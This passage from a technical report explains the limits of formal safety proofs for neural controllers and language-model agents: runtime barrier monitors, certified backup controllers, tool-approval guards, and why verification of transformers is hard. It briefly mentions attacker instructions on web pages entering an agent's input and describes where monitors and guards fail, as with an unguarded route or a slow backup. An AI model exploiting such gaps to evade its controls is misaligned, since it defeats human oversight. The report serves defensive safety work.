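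If any of them is false, the proof remains correct but safety no longer follows from it.

**Weights and arithmetic.** Engineers often compress a network or train it further before release. Suppose a proof shows that the neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + x_t), which stores a bit as the sign of h, keeps that bit under inputs of magnitude up to 0.5. If compression changes the weight from 2 to 1.9, the largest opposing input that the neuron can withstand indefinitely falls from 0.533 to 0.463, so a constant input of −0.5 flips a positive bit. The best remedy is to verify the final file after all compression, allow for rounding errors in the proof, and have the system confirm at start-up that it has loaded that file. Any later update needs a new proof.

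Yin and colleagues trained their steering controller on roads with curves as tight as a 200-metre radius, but their proof assumes a straight road, so the certificate doesn't cover curves. To extend the certificate to curved roads, the analyst can add the curvature to the proof as a disturbance. A simple program can also raise an alarm when a measurement leaves the assumed range.

An alarm of this kind doesn't work when the perturbation set is defined around a clean input, because a deployed network receives only the disturbed input. A verifier can instead compute a certificate around the input it receives. If the label is constant within ε of that input and the disturbance is at most ε, the clean input has the same label. The verifier must process inputs as fast as they arrive.

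**The environment model.** Akintunde and colleagues verified their agent against a second neural network that approximates the pendulum, and Shen and Chou's guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the training data drive through it.

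An engineer can widen the model to allow for errors, and Shen and Chou suggest setting the width by conformal prediction, which uses the model's measured errors on new data to bound the next error. After 99 measured errors, the chance that the next error is larger than all of them is at most 1%, if all 100 are statistically interchangeable. They can fail to be interchangeable in a closed loop, because an agent that changes its behaviour also changes which situations it meets. Delgrange proposes that the verifier treat poorly explored routes as uncertified until the agent has more data.

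A certificate covers only the property that was specified. The pendulum test limited movement only to the left, so an agent that let the pendulum fall to the right would have passed. Similarly, an agent can be robust and still take the same harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system, for every input in the perturbation set. It helps to state properties in terms of the environment, such as which places a robot may enter, and to have people who know the hazards review them. Some harms, such as deception, have no agreed formal definition.

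A proof for 8 steps covers only the beginning of a task that lasts for hours. The strongest remedy is an invariant with an unlimited horizon. If nobody can find one, the system can renew a shorter guarantee as it runs.

### Checking certificates during operation

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that renews a guarantee in this way. The monitor takes a barrier function represented by a ReLU network and checks its conditions only in the region that the system could soon enter.

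The saving can be very large. A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10¹² points, while about 100 points cover a single path at the same spacing. The monitor has to cover a region around the path because it doesn't know the future exactly, but this region is usually much smaller than the full space. At each step, it does the following:

1. It computes all states that the system could reach within a fixed time, given the limits on the controls.
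2. If none of these states is unsafe, it lets the system continue.
3. If some are unsafe, it finds the boundary where the barrier function is zero and checks the barrier conditions on the nearby linear pieces of the network.
4. If a check fails, it gives a warning and can hand control to a backup.

The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and a new control action every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to certify a barrier network with two layers of 8 neurons, but produced no result after two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor looked ahead up to 200 steps (20 seconds) and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average.

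For a faulty barrier network with 16 layers of 16 neurons, increasing the monitor's lookahead from 40 to 200 steps raised the number of runs with warnings from 5 to 181 out of 323. A warning doesn't mean that the satellite would have become unsafe, because the lookahead includes states that the satellite will never visit, and longer lookaheads include more of them.

The soundness proof requires every check to finish within one control interval, and an average time can't establish that. The monitor also predicts future states with a model of the satellite, so it depends on the same assumption about the environment as the other methods. Henzinger and colleagues add that the backup may not react in time when the system is close to the edge of its safe region.

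### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. All five premises apply to such an agent but are much harder to establish.

Most language models are transformers, which store new numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) they read instead of compressing the past into a hidden state of fixed size. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token holds about 6.6 billion numbers after 100,000 tokens. The recurrent networks in earlier sections often carried 64 or fewer. An invariant for a transformer would have to describe a state that grows at every step or, if the program limits the length of the text, a state with billions of coordinates.

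Tokens are also discrete, so no word differs from "send" by 0.01 in the way that one sensor reading can differ from another. An analyst can allow small changes in the vectors that represent tokens, as Du and colleagues did for characters in web addresses. But most of the vectors this allows correspond to no token, and it excludes many harmful substitutions. Checking substitutions one by one soon becomes impossible, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 100 million variants with one token replaced and about 5 × 10¹⁵ with two.

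Many agents choose each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions, and the guarantee has to limit the probability of harm. Suppose a change to the prompt can alter the probability of any event at the next token by at most δ, whatever text has come before. These changes can accumulate over many tokens, as independent failures do. With δ = 0.0001, the probability of harm could change by up to 63 percentage points over 10,000 tokens, so even a strong guarantee for one token becomes weak over a long task. If the agent always takes the most likely token, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can switch the order of two nearly equal candidates, and the later text may then be completely different.

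Tools connect the agent to an environment that nobody can model fully. A web page can contain any text, including instructions from an attacker, and this text becomes part of the agent's next input. A code interpreter can run any program, so deciding whether the agent will ever take some action is at least as hard as the halting problem.

External memory gives old inputs another way to affect later behavior. An agent may save notes in a file and read them in a new session, after the program has cleared the model's context. The file preserves old inputs even if the model provably forgets them, so the analyst would have to treat the file as part of the state.

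The networks in these studies are also far smaller than large language models. Those in this section's closed-loop experiments range from 16 hidden units to a few hundred neurons. Revay and colleagues' aircraft models, which have a built-in guarantee for every horizon, have about 118,000 parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 68,000 times as large. Hosseini and colleagues' framework includes state space models, which some language models use as layers, but they tested it on simulated control tasks and games.

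When an agent encounters something new, such as a blocked corridor, Delgrange proposes having a language model write a formal description of the task and a program that models the environment. A model checker would test the program against the description and return any counterexamples so the language model could make corrections. The agent could then plan with the verified program.

This is a research agenda. A successful check would prove that the program satisfies the formal description, but not that the program matches the real warehouse, that the description expresses what people want, or that the language model will behave well in other situations. Delgrange also points out that many existing methods for combining learning with verification need an accurate model of the environment or its safety-relevant parts, and that this assumption fails in open-ended settings.

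### Certifying a small part of a large system

These obstacles apply to proofs about the whole agent. A certificate for a small component can still give a strong guarantee, and sometimes the proof needs no information about the rest of the system.

Suppose a language model controls the position p of a machine by requesting movements, and the actual movement can differ from the instructed one by up to 0.1. A short program replaces each request with the nearest movement that would, without error, bring p between −0.9 and 0.9. If p starts between −1 and 1, it therefore stays there at every step. The proof holds for any language model and any prompt because it covers every possible request.

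The same idea works with a certified controller as a backup. Runtime-assurance designs, such as the Simplex architecture that Henzinger and colleagues describe, let a complex controller act while the system is safe and switch to a verified one when the system nears danger. The backup could be a controller with a certified region like the ones Yin and colleagues compute. If the switch happens while the state is inside that region, the proof guarantees a return to the resting state. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor needs no access to the main controller beyond the limits on its actions, so that controller's size doesn't affect the check.

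For an agent that works with software, the component could be a program that approves or rejects each use of a tool. It might allow the agent to read files in one folder and block all other access. Such a program can be short enough for ordinary software verification. It has to control every way the agent can act, because one unguarded route makes the guarantee irrelevant. Stricter rules also block more useful work.

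This approach works best when the harm depends on quantities that a program can measure, such as position, speed, temperature or spending, and is much weaker when the harm depends on meaning. For example, a verified limit can stop an agent from spending more than $100 a day, but it can't stop the agent from sending that money to a fraudster.
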